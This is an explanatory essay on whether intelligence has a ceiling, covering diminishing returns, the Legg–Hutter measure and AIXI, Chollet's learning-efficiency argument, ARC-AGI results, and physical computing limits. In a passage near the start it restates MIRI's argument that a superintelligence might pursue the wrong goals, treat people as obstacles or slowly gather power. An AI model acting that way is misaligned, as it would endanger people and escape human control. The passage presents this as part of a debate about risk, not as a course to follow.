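# Is there a ceiling on intelligence? Diminishing returns, engineering analogies and the limits of machine intelligence

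## What a ceiling and diminishing returns would mean

A ceiling on intelligence would be a level of capability that no system, living or artificial, could exceed, however many resources it had. Computer scientists, philosophers and economists disagree about whether such a ceiling exists and where it would lie. They also disagree about a weaker claim, often confused with the first, that intelligence has diminishing returns, so that each additional unit of computing power, data or research improves capability less than the one before. The dispute matters most in arguments about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), because many of them assume that machines can become far more capable than people.

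The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, expects human extinction if anyone uses today's methods to build superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. The first key point in MIRI's *The Problem* is "There isn't a ceiling at human-level capabilities", a claim that rests largely on comparisons between computers and brains. The next points depend on this claim. They are that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals with great persistence, and that its developers would very likely fail to give it the right ones. In MIRI's view, a machine that treats people as obstacles may be only a nuisance while it is less intelligent than they are, but becomes an enormous problem once it is more intelligent.

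Katja Grace was less sure of this step in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), a list of gaps in the argument for existential risk ("x-risk"). She called it an open question how much "headroom" lies above human performance in the fields that matter. She guessed there was a lot, but did not find this obvious. A low ceiling would weaken the case for catastrophe but not refute it, because her outline of the argument also shows that disaster need not require machines far more intelligent than humans. Minds only mildly beyond ours might come up with some highly destructive ideas, or machines might gather power slowly.

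### Three questions

People who argue about a ceiling on intelligence may be asking whether a maximum exists, how far above human level it would be, or how fast gains shrink as intelligence rises. An answer to one of these questions settles little about the others.

People disagree less about whether intelligence has a ceiling than the tone of the debate suggests. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, reviewing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), accused Bostrom of treating intelligence as "a potentially infinite quantity". MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replied that Bostrom had claimed no such thing and expected growth to slow as a system neared the physical limits of information processing. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a later book by MIRI authors, also grants that capabilities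 can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. It denies only that these must fall close to the human range.

So the disagreement is mostly about where the ceiling is. Proof that intelligence has a maximum would not refute the risk argument unless it also showed that the maximum is near human level. The speed of light, for example, is a limit on speed, but it is far too high to affect aircraft design. The AI researcher François Chollet conjectures that intelligence has an optimum and that smart people are already fairly close to it.

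"Human level" is a loose phrase. It means the range of performance of skilled people on a stated task, and machines have already passed it on many tasks. In 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. The economist Noah Smith wrote in his newsletter Noahpinion that people can still find mental tasks at which they beat machines, but that these advantages tend to vanish almost as quickly as anyone identifies them.

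### Diminishing returns with and without a ceiling

Slowing gains do not imply a limit, as two invented quantities show. The first rises by one point with every tenfold increase in input and has no maximum. The second has a maximum of 10 and closes half the remaining gap with every tenfold increase.

| Input, as a multiple of the start | Quantity without a ceiling | Quantity with a ceiling of 10 |
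|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 100 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 8.75 |
| 1 million | 6 | 9.84 |
| 10 billion | 10 | 9.99 |
| 1 trillion | 12 | 9.998 |

Both quantities have diminishing returns. In the middle column, the first point takes 9 extra units of input, the second takes 90 and the third takes 900. Yet with enough input that quantity passes any number, while the other never reaches 10.

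For most of the table, though, the quantity with the ceiling is ahead, and it falls behind only once the input has grown ten-billionfold. Someone who can increase the input a thousandfold gains very little from knowing which quantity has a limit. That person needs to know how high each one gets with that increase.

The choice of axis also matters. The middle column makes a curve that flattens until it looks almost level when plotted against raw input, but a straight line when plotted against tenfold steps in input. A chart of slowing progress is therefore weak evidence for a ceiling, unless there is some independent reason to think its axes measure the right thing. Steady progress doesn't rule out a ceiling either, because returns don't have to diminish before a ceiling is reached. A learner of tic-tac-toe could improve at a steady rate until it played perfectly, after which no further improvement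 would be possible.

### Building intelligence and using it

"Returns to intelligence" can mean returns to building intelligence, which are the capability gained from more computing power, data or research. It can also mean returns to using intelligence, which are the improvement in real outcomes when a more capable system acts. Either can be large while the other is small.

Consider first a case where building looks disappointing and using does not. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked how long a task a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) can finish if a single mistake ruins it. If the model gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets *t* steps right with probability *p* multiplied by itself *t* times. Set that equal to a required success rate *s*, solve for the number of steps *H*, and the result is

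*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

A model that is right 99% of the time per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. For a model that is right 99.9% of the time, the figure is about 693 steps. The second model scores less than one percentage point higher on a test of single steps, but it can do tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

The formula also shows that task length can keep doubling while each gain in accuracy is smaller than the last. To go from 1 step to 2, then 4, 8 and 16, accuracy per step must rise from 50% to about 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. Task length has no ceiling in this formula, even though accuracy can never exceed 100%.

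That derivation assumes that errors are independent, that their rate stays constant and that the model never recovers from one. Real models break these assumptions. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, models were given a list of numbers and instructions for looking them up and keeping a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but without intermediate reasoning, even the best fell below 50% success within 15 turns. This was partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, a problem that larger models also had. Models that reason before answering did not have this problem, and one of them, GPT-5, could execute more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. The formula is useful for explaining how small gains can compound, but not for forecasting how far they will.

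The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models the opposite case, in which intelligence is unlimited but outcomes are held back. Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* takes up a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had urged people to think about the "marginal returns to intelligence". In the model, research consists of many tasks that depend on one another, so the slow ones hold back the whole. Suppose that people account for two thirds of research spending and machines of all kinds for one third, and that the bottlenecks are strong. Overall output is then a harmonic average of the output of the separate tasks, so the least productive tasks dominate it. Jones cites estimates that put the median field of science and technology at about this strength. If the machines become infinitely good at everything they already do, progress speeds up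 by a factor of 1/(2/3)², or 2.25.

The factor falls further, to 1.44, if AI accounts for only half of the machines' work and microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings account for the rest.

But suppose these perfect machines also take over 90% of the tasks that people do now. The human share of the sum shrinks from two thirds to one fifteenth, and the factor rises to 15², or 225. The value of extra intelligence therefore depends heavily on how many tasks it can be applied to.

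### What "more intelligent" can mean

All this assumes that one system can be more intelligent than another. The working definition behind most of the debate comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. For *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), they gathered dozens of earlier definitions and looked for common features. They concluded that intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with its surroundings, relates to success at some goal, and depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and surroundings. They combined these features to define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they turned into an equation in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks the verbal version among the closest things the field has to a consensus.

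The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He thinks this definition describes power rather than intelligence, and that power in the real world comes largely from authority and trust.

Patel's objection is fair against the loose wording but weaker against the stricter reading. MIRI had already given that reading in its reply to Davis, where "intelligence" names the kind of power that does not depend on an agent's physical strength or the particularities of its environment. Stalin's office was part of his environment, so to judge his intelligence one would have to put other people in that office, put Stalin in a laboratory or a village shop, and compare the results. Patel's warning that intelligence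 measured this way may not bring much power still stands, and it concerns the returns to using intelligence.

A second complaint is that intelligence is not a single quantity. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2017 that it has many dimensions, and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless concept. Both sides accept the first claim. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts it outright, and MIRI's reply to Davis describes Bostrom's single dimension as a simplification for illustration. Chess programs and calculators, for example, far outdo people at one thing and can do almost nothing else, so any overall score depends on how much each ability counts.

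In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that there are so many possible goals and environments that any weighting of them would be arbitrary. Suppose one system scores 9 in mathematics and 3 in vision, and another scores 5 and 6. The first has the higher average if both skills count equally (6 to 5.5), but the second does if vision counts double (about 5.7 to 5).

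But the second half of Kelly's argument does not follow. If the first system's score in vision rose from 3 to 7, it would score higher overall under every possible weighting. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* gives a baseball example. Playing center field takes running, throwing, hitting and other skills, but every major-league center fielder is vastly better at it than an ordinary person because he is better at each of them. Similarly, "more intelligent" can mean better at every task or nearly every task, even if there is no single scale of intelligence.

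The "nearly" is still somewhat arbitrary, because someone has to decide which tasks to count. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will ever outperform people at virtually everything. They expect machines to combine superhuman strengths with odd failures as long as their design differs from ours. They may well be right, but the risk argument can still hold. Bostrom was concerned with a short list of abilities, including strategy, hacking, persuasion and technological research, and a machine far ahead on those would be dangerous even if it remained poor at some tasks people find easy.

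If intelligence is many abilities, a ceiling on intelligence is a collection of ceilings, each the best possible performance on one task. Some could be slightly above human performance and others far above it.

### Irreducible error

Some tasks have a ceiling that does not depend on the mind performing them. Suppose a player must call each toss of a coin in advance, knowing only that it lands heads 70% of the time. The best strategy is to call heads every time, which is right 70% of the time. A player who instead calls heads on a random 70% of tosses, to match the coin, is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A superintelligence with the same information would do no better than a child who had noticed the bias and always called heads.

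That remaining 30% is irreducible error, the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the information available. Irreducible error can put a ceiling on things that otherwise have none. In the calculation of task length above, an irreducible error of 1% at each step would limit every system, however capable, to about 69 steps unless it could notice and repair its mistakes.

The irreducible error can shrink when more information is available, even if the coin is the same. Someone who could film the coin leaving the thumb and compute its spin before it landed might call far more than 70% of tosses correctly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Noahpinion quotes, believe that trained people are already close to the limit that chance imposes in many fields, including election forecasting. For that to hold against much more capable machines, people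 must already make good use of the evidence they have, and there must be little further evidence that a machine could find.

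## Definitions of intelligence that imply a maximum

Some definitions of intelligence imply a maximum. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned their definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into an equation whose result can never exceed 1. François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning, and his conjecture that smart people are already near the optimum rests on that definition.

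### The Legg–Hutter measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, an agent π and an environment μ take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and earns a reward when it is right. Almost any game, test or job fits this pattern, because the rewards can stand for any goal. The agent's score, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is

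Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ).

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer can simulate, including those that involve chance. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a random string of that length usually needs a program about as long as itself.

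The factor 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the environment's weight. It halves with every extra bit needed to describe the environment, so an environment that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. The weights favor agents that expect the simple rule. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for measuring intelligence.

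The score cannot exceed 1 because it is a weighted sum of values of *V* that are each at most 1, and the weights add up to at most 1. *V* has this limit because Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1. Each weight is the chance of producing a particular program by tossing a coin for each bit, which is 2^(−*n*) for a program of *n* bits. The computer in the definition accepts no program that is the beginning of another, so a run of tosses can produce at most one program, and the chances of all the programs together cannot exceed 1.

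Legg and Hutter chose to cap rewards. Without a cap, an endless stream of rewards could add up to infinity, unless they picked a rate at which later rewards count for less. The maximum is therefore partly a result of how the measure adds up rewards. It doesn't show that intelligence has a limit, just as a maximum mark of 100 on an exam doesn't show that knowledge has one.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had already described and named. At each turn, AIXI considers every computable environment that could have produced its experience so far, and weights each by its simplicity and by how well it predicted that experience. It then considers all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No agent can score higher, because the measure averages reward over the same environments with the same starting weights, and AIXI maximizes that average.

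Even AIXI falls short of a score of 1. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that some environments give no reward whatever the agent does. Others punish sensible choices. In an example from *Universal Intelligence*, a stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" Each "yes" wins the note until the thirteenth "yes", when the stranger shoots the player. An intelligent player says yes and dies, while a dim one who has missed the pattern might survive. AIXI could not foresee the gun either, so its shortfall is a kind of irreducible error.

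No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment. Proving that a program is the shortest one for a job requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those never stop running, and no general method can tell which. Even if *K* were known, calculating all possible futures would take far too long.

A computable agent can nevertheless come as close to the maximum as one likes. Leike and Hutter prove this for a version of the measure in which distant rewards count for little. Their agent looks up AIXI's choices for the first *k* steps in a stored table and then acts arbitrarily. If *k* is large enough, the remaining steps hardly matter. This is not a practical way to build an agent, however. If the environment can respond in ten ways at each step, a table for 100 steps needs more than 10^100 entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe,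 and filling it in would require working out AIXI's choices.

### Why the scores depend on a reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and a description that is short in one language may be long in another. In the theory, the language is that of a reference machine, an idealized computer that runs the programs. *Universal Intelligence* acknowledges that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

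Leike and Hutter showed how large the effect can be. Suppose AIXI's first action is to go left. One can design a reference machine on which one environment is so simple that it gets 99.9% of the total weight. In that environment, going left first brings zero reward forever, and any other first move brings full reward forever. AIXI, built for the original machine, then scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts by going right scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any computable agent, including one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost the maximum. They concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

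These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test for a natural one. A translator program can convert descriptions from one machine to another, so complexities differ by no more than the translator's length. This limit is usually offered as reassurance, but even a 100-bit translator, which is tiny for real software, allows an environment's weight to change by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

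Every choice of reference machine therefore gives a maximum, but it takes a particular choice to say who is near it.

### The no-free-lunch theorem and Chollet's 2017 essay

Legg and Hutter could not have avoided this difficulty by weighting all problems equally. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s, imply that all methods of learning or searching perform equally well on average when every possible problem has equal weight. For example, suppose a player sees the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence and must guess the third. Each opening pair continues with 0 in one sequence and with 1 in another, so every rule for guessing is right in exactly four of the eight possible sequences. Random guessing is also right in four on average.

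One learner can be generally more intelligent than another in the real world, though people sometimes take the theorem to rule this out. It would do so only if all possible problems came up equally often. In our world, objects persist, causes have regular effects, and the recent past is a decent guide to the near future, so one learner can beat another at every task that ever comes up and do worse only on problems that nobody faces. The theorem places no ceiling on performance in our world and gives no estimate of how well people do in it.

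Chollet relied on the theorem in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, which argued against the idea that an AI could repeatedly improve itself until it far surpassed people. He reasoned that if no problem-solver is good at everything, every mind is specialized for its circumstances, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long. He added that surroundings limit what a mind can become, and that most human problem-solving ability lies in civilization rather than in individual brains. He considered science a self-improving system too, yet thought it advanced at a roughly steady pace despite ever more people and better tools.

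Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied the same year. He objected that the theorem is about a world without regularities, whereas ours has them. People can design both beaver dams and beehives, although human brains evolved for neither. Surroundings also cannot fully explain intelligence, since a chimpanzee raised in a human home does not become a scientist.

Yudkowsky was right about the theorem, and Chollet (2019) himself agrees in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that the tasks that matter in our universe are not a uniform sample of all possible tasks. The argument from civilization is better, because a single brain without books, tools or colleagues achieves little. But a machine can use books and tools too, so this is hardly a limit specific to machines. The record of science is poor evidence about what would happen if researchers became more capable, because it comes from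 centuries in which their brains stayed much the same.

### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet's 2019 paper offers a different definition. He objects to judging intelligence by skill, because a developer can buy skill with enough data or built-in knowledge. A program that stores a vast number of game situations and copies the best response to the nearest one could master any video game that supplies unlimited practice, and it would be no better prepared for the next game. Chollet therefore measures how much a system makes of the information it has. In simplified form, its score on one task is

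skill × generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

Prior knowledge is the information about the task the system has before it starts learning. Experience is the new, relevant information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the final test requires more than the practice did. If two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult material, and one needs a tenth as much information as the other, it scores ten times as high. For an overall score, Chollet averages the scores on a chosen set of tasks, weighting each by the value someone assigns to the task.

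Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. He rejects Legg and Hutter's hope of a single scale for all minds, and says that any measure must refer to a chosen range of tasks, which in practice is the human range.

Chollet's formula also has a reference-machine problem. The logician Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that generalization difficulty is a ratio of two program lengths. If the lengths are 1 and 100 bits, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, the ratio for the same task becomes 1,000,001 to 1,000,100, which is nearly 1, the maximum difficulty. Gurevich adds that no program can calculate these lengths, or even approximate them, and that Chollet proves no theorems about his measure. The 2019 paper therefore contains no proof that the score has a maximum. In it, Chollet also wrote that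 he saw no prior reason to treat human efficiency as an upper bound.

### Chollet's argument of March 2026

Chollet went further in a series of posts in March 2026, which Noahpinion quotes at length. He compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because more polishing changes little once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. The argument has four premises.

1. Intelligence is a conversion ratio, the rate at which a system turns information into skill.
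2. This ratio has an upper bound.
3. Smart people are not quite at the bound, but they are fairly near it.
4. Machines' other advantages, such as speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, are mostly available to people through tools.

If all four hold, no machine can be vastly more capable than smart people with good tools.

Defining intelligence as a conversion ratio is a choice, so evidence cannot refute it. But a limit on the ratio does not limit the result, which also depends on how much goes in. A sawmill that wastes no wood still produces more planks when it receives more logs. Likewise, a system that learned no more efficiently than a person, but from a million times as much experience, could be far more skilled than any person. Chollet acknowledges this when he complains that developers can raise a system's skill by giving it more training data. People worried about dangerous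 machines care about what the machines can do, however inefficiently they learned it.

The ratio plausibly has a bound, because irreducible error limits what any learner can get out of a given body of data. The blogger Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, identifies the optimum with Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that weights all computable explanations by their simplicity. Solomonoff induction is the predictive part of AIXI, and it depends less on the reference machine than AIXI does. Leike and Hutter note that when it predicts a sequence that follows a definite rule, switching machines changes the number of errors by at most a constant, although that constant may be large. An optimum is therefore better defined for pure prediction than for intelligent action.

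The dispute is mainly about the other two premises, and here there is some evidence.

### Human and machine scores on ARC-AGI

Chollet's 2019 paper introduced a test of learning efficiency, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of colored grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For years people scored far higher than machines, which seemed to support the idea that human learning is close to optimal. Towell, who otherwise disagrees with Chollet, accepted this evidence, citing scores of about 85% for humans and much lower ones for AI.

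That comparison is out of date. *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, in The Decoder, reports that by July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the original puzzles and 90.4% on a harder second version, ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best entry in the 2026 competition for programs that run offline scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up from a winning score of 24.03% the year before.

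The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Human testers collectively solved all 135. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score depends on the ratio of a human player's actions to the system's, squared. If a person needs 10 actions on a level and the machine needs 100, the machine gets 1% for that level. Machine scores rose from almost zero to the maximum within nine months.

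| Month in 2026 | Model | Set-up | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best models at launch | Official | Under 1% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own, reasoning kept between moves | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Official, only chosen notes kept | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Adapter, reasoning kept between moves | 99.9% |
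| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapter | 100% |

ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the tests, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. R&D World reports that the model used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level in a run with the adapter.

The earlier results never supported the claim that smart people are near the optimum. People scored 85% and machines far less, which showed that people learned more efficiently than the machines of the day, but both could still have been far from the best possible. The new results give a lower bound on the optimum, because anything a machine achieves must be possible. If Astra can finish levels in about half the moves of a typical person, the optimum is at least that far above a typical person on those levels.

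Chollet was talking about smart people, however, and the median tester is a lower standard. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize later switched to the median player so that one unusually efficient run would no longer set the baseline, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. An exceptional player might come much closer to Astra. Constantin (2026) also reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so the exact margin should be treated with some caution.

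A more serious problem is that counting moves captures only part of Chollet's ratio. The count leaves out the model's internal computation and everything it absorbed in training, which for a large language model is far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Some of that training may have resembled the test. Claude Opus 5 was developed when the format of ARC-AGI-3 was already public. Its improvement over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Chollet's formula puts all that prior knowledge in the denominator, so a person who learns a new game in a few minutes may still count as more intelligent than the model.

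Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports ARC Prize's own warning that a perfect score does not prove general intelligence, because closed puzzles with fixed rules leave out much of what makes the real world hard. The tests therefore have not refuted Chollet's third premise, but they have removed the best evidence for it, since people no longer clearly outdo machines at learning unfamiliar games in few moves.

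People are also far from the optimum on some tasks, and Chollet listed several in 2019. They struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads. They are good at finding a short route through points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than the crude rule of always going to the farthest point next. They handle two-dimensional puzzles well, three-dimensional ones less well, and four-dimensional ones hardly at all. Chollet argues that this is because evolution fitted human minds to a narrow range of problems. If so, people could be near the optimum only on problems in that range.

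Towell draws the same conclusion from the no-free-lunch theorem, which he says guarantees that people do badly on problems evolution did not test. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it concerns an average over all possible problems, and the bad performance could fall entirely on problems that never arise. Chollet's examples are much better evidence, because researchers can observe people failing at them.

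### Whether tools can replace working memory and speed

The last premise is that people can get most of a machine's other advantages from notebooks, databases and computers. Towell thinks this is the weakest point in the argument. A notebook adds storage, but working memory still limits how many things a person can relate to one another at once, which Towell puts at about seven. Someone who writes down 500 variables can look up any of them but still has to think about them a few at a time, so they will miss a pattern that involves all 500 and can't be seen in any group of seven.

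His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A protein's shape depends on many parts that all affect one another. Scientists worked on the problem for decades with notebooks, databases and supercomputers. AlphaFold then predicted shapes by a process that no person can fully follow.

Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is a tool that people use. But if the premise includes tools like that, it is trivially true, because a person with access to a superintelligence could do whatever the superintelligence could do, for as long as it cooperated. The premise limits how far machines can surpass people only if it is restricted to tools that leave the thinking to the person.

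Noah Smith makes a related objection in Noahpinion. Groups of people can divide up a problem that is too big for any one of them, but each has to understand some part of the pattern and explain it to the others. Smith suggests that some regularities, which he calls "cloud laws", are too complex and diffuse for this. His main example is language. Linguists searched for decades for simple laws of how people communicate, with little success, and then language models learned to write like people, though no one can state the rules they follow. This example is enough to show that such patterns exist. Smith suspects that economics, turbulence and plasma physics may contain similar regularities, but this is speculative, and some of these fields may instead be chaotic, with no such regularities to find.

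The ARC-AGI-3 results offer an indirect test of whether notes can replace working memory. In ARC Prize's official set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. At the highest level of effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with notes alone and 98.6% with the adapter. The gap was wider at medium effort, at 38.6% against 98.4%. OpenAI had seen a similar effect in July with an older model, as the title of its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) indicates. The comparison with people is imperfect, because people do not lose their train of thought after every move. But a capable model that could write down whatever it liked still did much worse when it had only its notes.

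Speed is even harder to get from a tool. A calculator speeds up arithmetic, but the person still has to decide what to calculate and how to interpret the answer. A machine that thought a thousand times as fast as a person would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. To match it, a thousand people would have to divide the work, which is possible only when the steps do not depend on one another.

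### The distance from people to the maximum

Accepting both definitions, and the maximum each implies, does not settle whether machines can far surpass people. Legg and Hutter did not calculate a score for humans. They thought people would do well in very simple environments but found it hard to predict how people would do in complex ones, and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might already compare well with humans.

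Even an exact human score would be hard to interpret. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 10^(−301) in the Legg–Hutter score, and one that contained laboratories, markets and governments would presumably take far more bits. An agent could go from failing completely to performing perfectly in such an environment, and its score would barely change. Two agents could therefore both score very close to the maximum even if one far outperformed the other in everything people care about.

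Chollet's ratio is hard to interpret because no one can measure it. If people convert information into skill at 80% of the best possible rate, a perfect learner would gain only a quarter more skill than they do from the same information, but if they do so at 1%, it would gain a hundred times as much. ARC-AGI scores don't distinguish these cases, because the test compares machines with people and cannot compare either with the optimum.

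## Limits set by physics and by the difficulty of problems

Physics limits what any computer can do, however one defines intelligence. Researchers can calculate some of these limits, which are far above what today's hardware achieves. Mathematics also imposes limits, because some problems seem to need so many steps that even an enormous gain in computing power barely helps.

### Landauer's limit

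A computer that erases information must give off heat, and in 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum amount. A bit is a 0 or a 1, and erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. Afterwards nothing in the memory distinguishes the two possible pasts. The laws of physics do not let the difference vanish altogether, so it ends up in the random motion of the surrounding atoms, which is heat. The minimum energy per erased bit is

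*kT* ln 2,

where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10^(−21) joules. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a meter, therefore pays for about 3 × 10^20 erasures.

Forethought's research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses the minimum energy needed to erase a bit to estimate a limit on the energy efficiency of AI chips. Most of a chip's work is arithmetic on pairs of numbers. If each number has 8 bits, an operation takes in 16 bits and outputs 8, so it erases at least 8. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 performed about 10^13 operations per joule, so their efficiency could improve by a factor of about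 3 million.

Allowing for only 10 erased bits per operation seems low, because an ordinary circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers contains a few hundred logic gates, most of which discard information. But even if a real circuit erased 1,000 bits per operation, there would still be room for a 30,000-fold improvement in energy efficiency.

Current chip designs will reach their limits much sooner. Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress*, a magazine essay written when GPT-4 was new, explains why transistors cannot keep shrinking. Once the energy needed to switch a transistor is close to that of random heat motion, the transistor turns on and off by itself. The light that manufacturers use to etch circuits also cannot draw details much finer than its wavelength. Forethought cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that current chip technology has room for a 200-fold gain in energy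 efficiency. The rest of the factor of 3 million would require new technology.

People can easily mistake engineering obstacles like these for a ceiling. An article in Asterisk noted that memory speed had grown only 30-fold in 20 years, while processor speed had grown 90,000-fold. It described a scenario in which slow memory delayed GPT-5 until 2040, but OpenAI released the model in 2025.

Even Landauer's limit can be avoided, at least in theory, because it applies only to operations that lose information. A computer that adds *x* and *y* and keeps only the sum cannot recover the two numbers. If it also keeps *x*, it can subtract to get *y* back, so it has erased nothing and the limit sets no minimum on the heat it releases. Engineers call this reversible computing. The extra values accumulate, and the machine has to store them or run the calculation backward to clear them, which takes space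 and time. Forethought mentions the possibility but doesn't quantify it.

Even a computer that erases nothing has a maximum speed. Raye's blog essay *Universal Limits on Intelligence* lists several such limits and recommends a 2000 paper in which the physicist Seth Lloyd asked how much a kilogram of matter could compute. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with energy *E* can pass through at most 4*E*/*h* distinguishable states per second, where *h* is Planck's constant. A kilogram of matter has about 9 × 10^16 joules of energy by Einstein's *E* = *mc*², so it can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 elementary operations per second.

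For comparison, Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations. Even if each of those took a thousand elementary operations, a kilogram of matter at Lloyd's limit could do the computation for more than 10^23 such lifetimes every second. A device at that limit would have turned all its mass into energy, and would resemble a nuclear explosion more than a computer. Lloyd's bound does limit computing speed, but it is much too high to matter to anyone building a machine.

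### Forethought's estimate of the room for growth

Forethought also estimated how far progress of every kind could go before reaching physical limits. It measured this progress in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | About 12 | Comparison with human learning |
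| Better chips | About 6 | Landauer's limit |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | About 5 | Share of electricity and available sunlight |
| More chips, with all the Sun's energy | About 14 | The Sun's total output |

The total is about 23 orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth, or 32 using all the energy the Sun emits. Forethought calls the note rough and adds that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches these limits.

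Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would allow chip production to grow about 300,000-fold. Capturing all of the Sun's output would add another factor of a billion.

However, a computer that used all of that energy would work less like a single mind than like many separate machines exchanging messages. If its parts circled the Sun at the Earth's distance, a signal would take more than 16 minutes to cross it.

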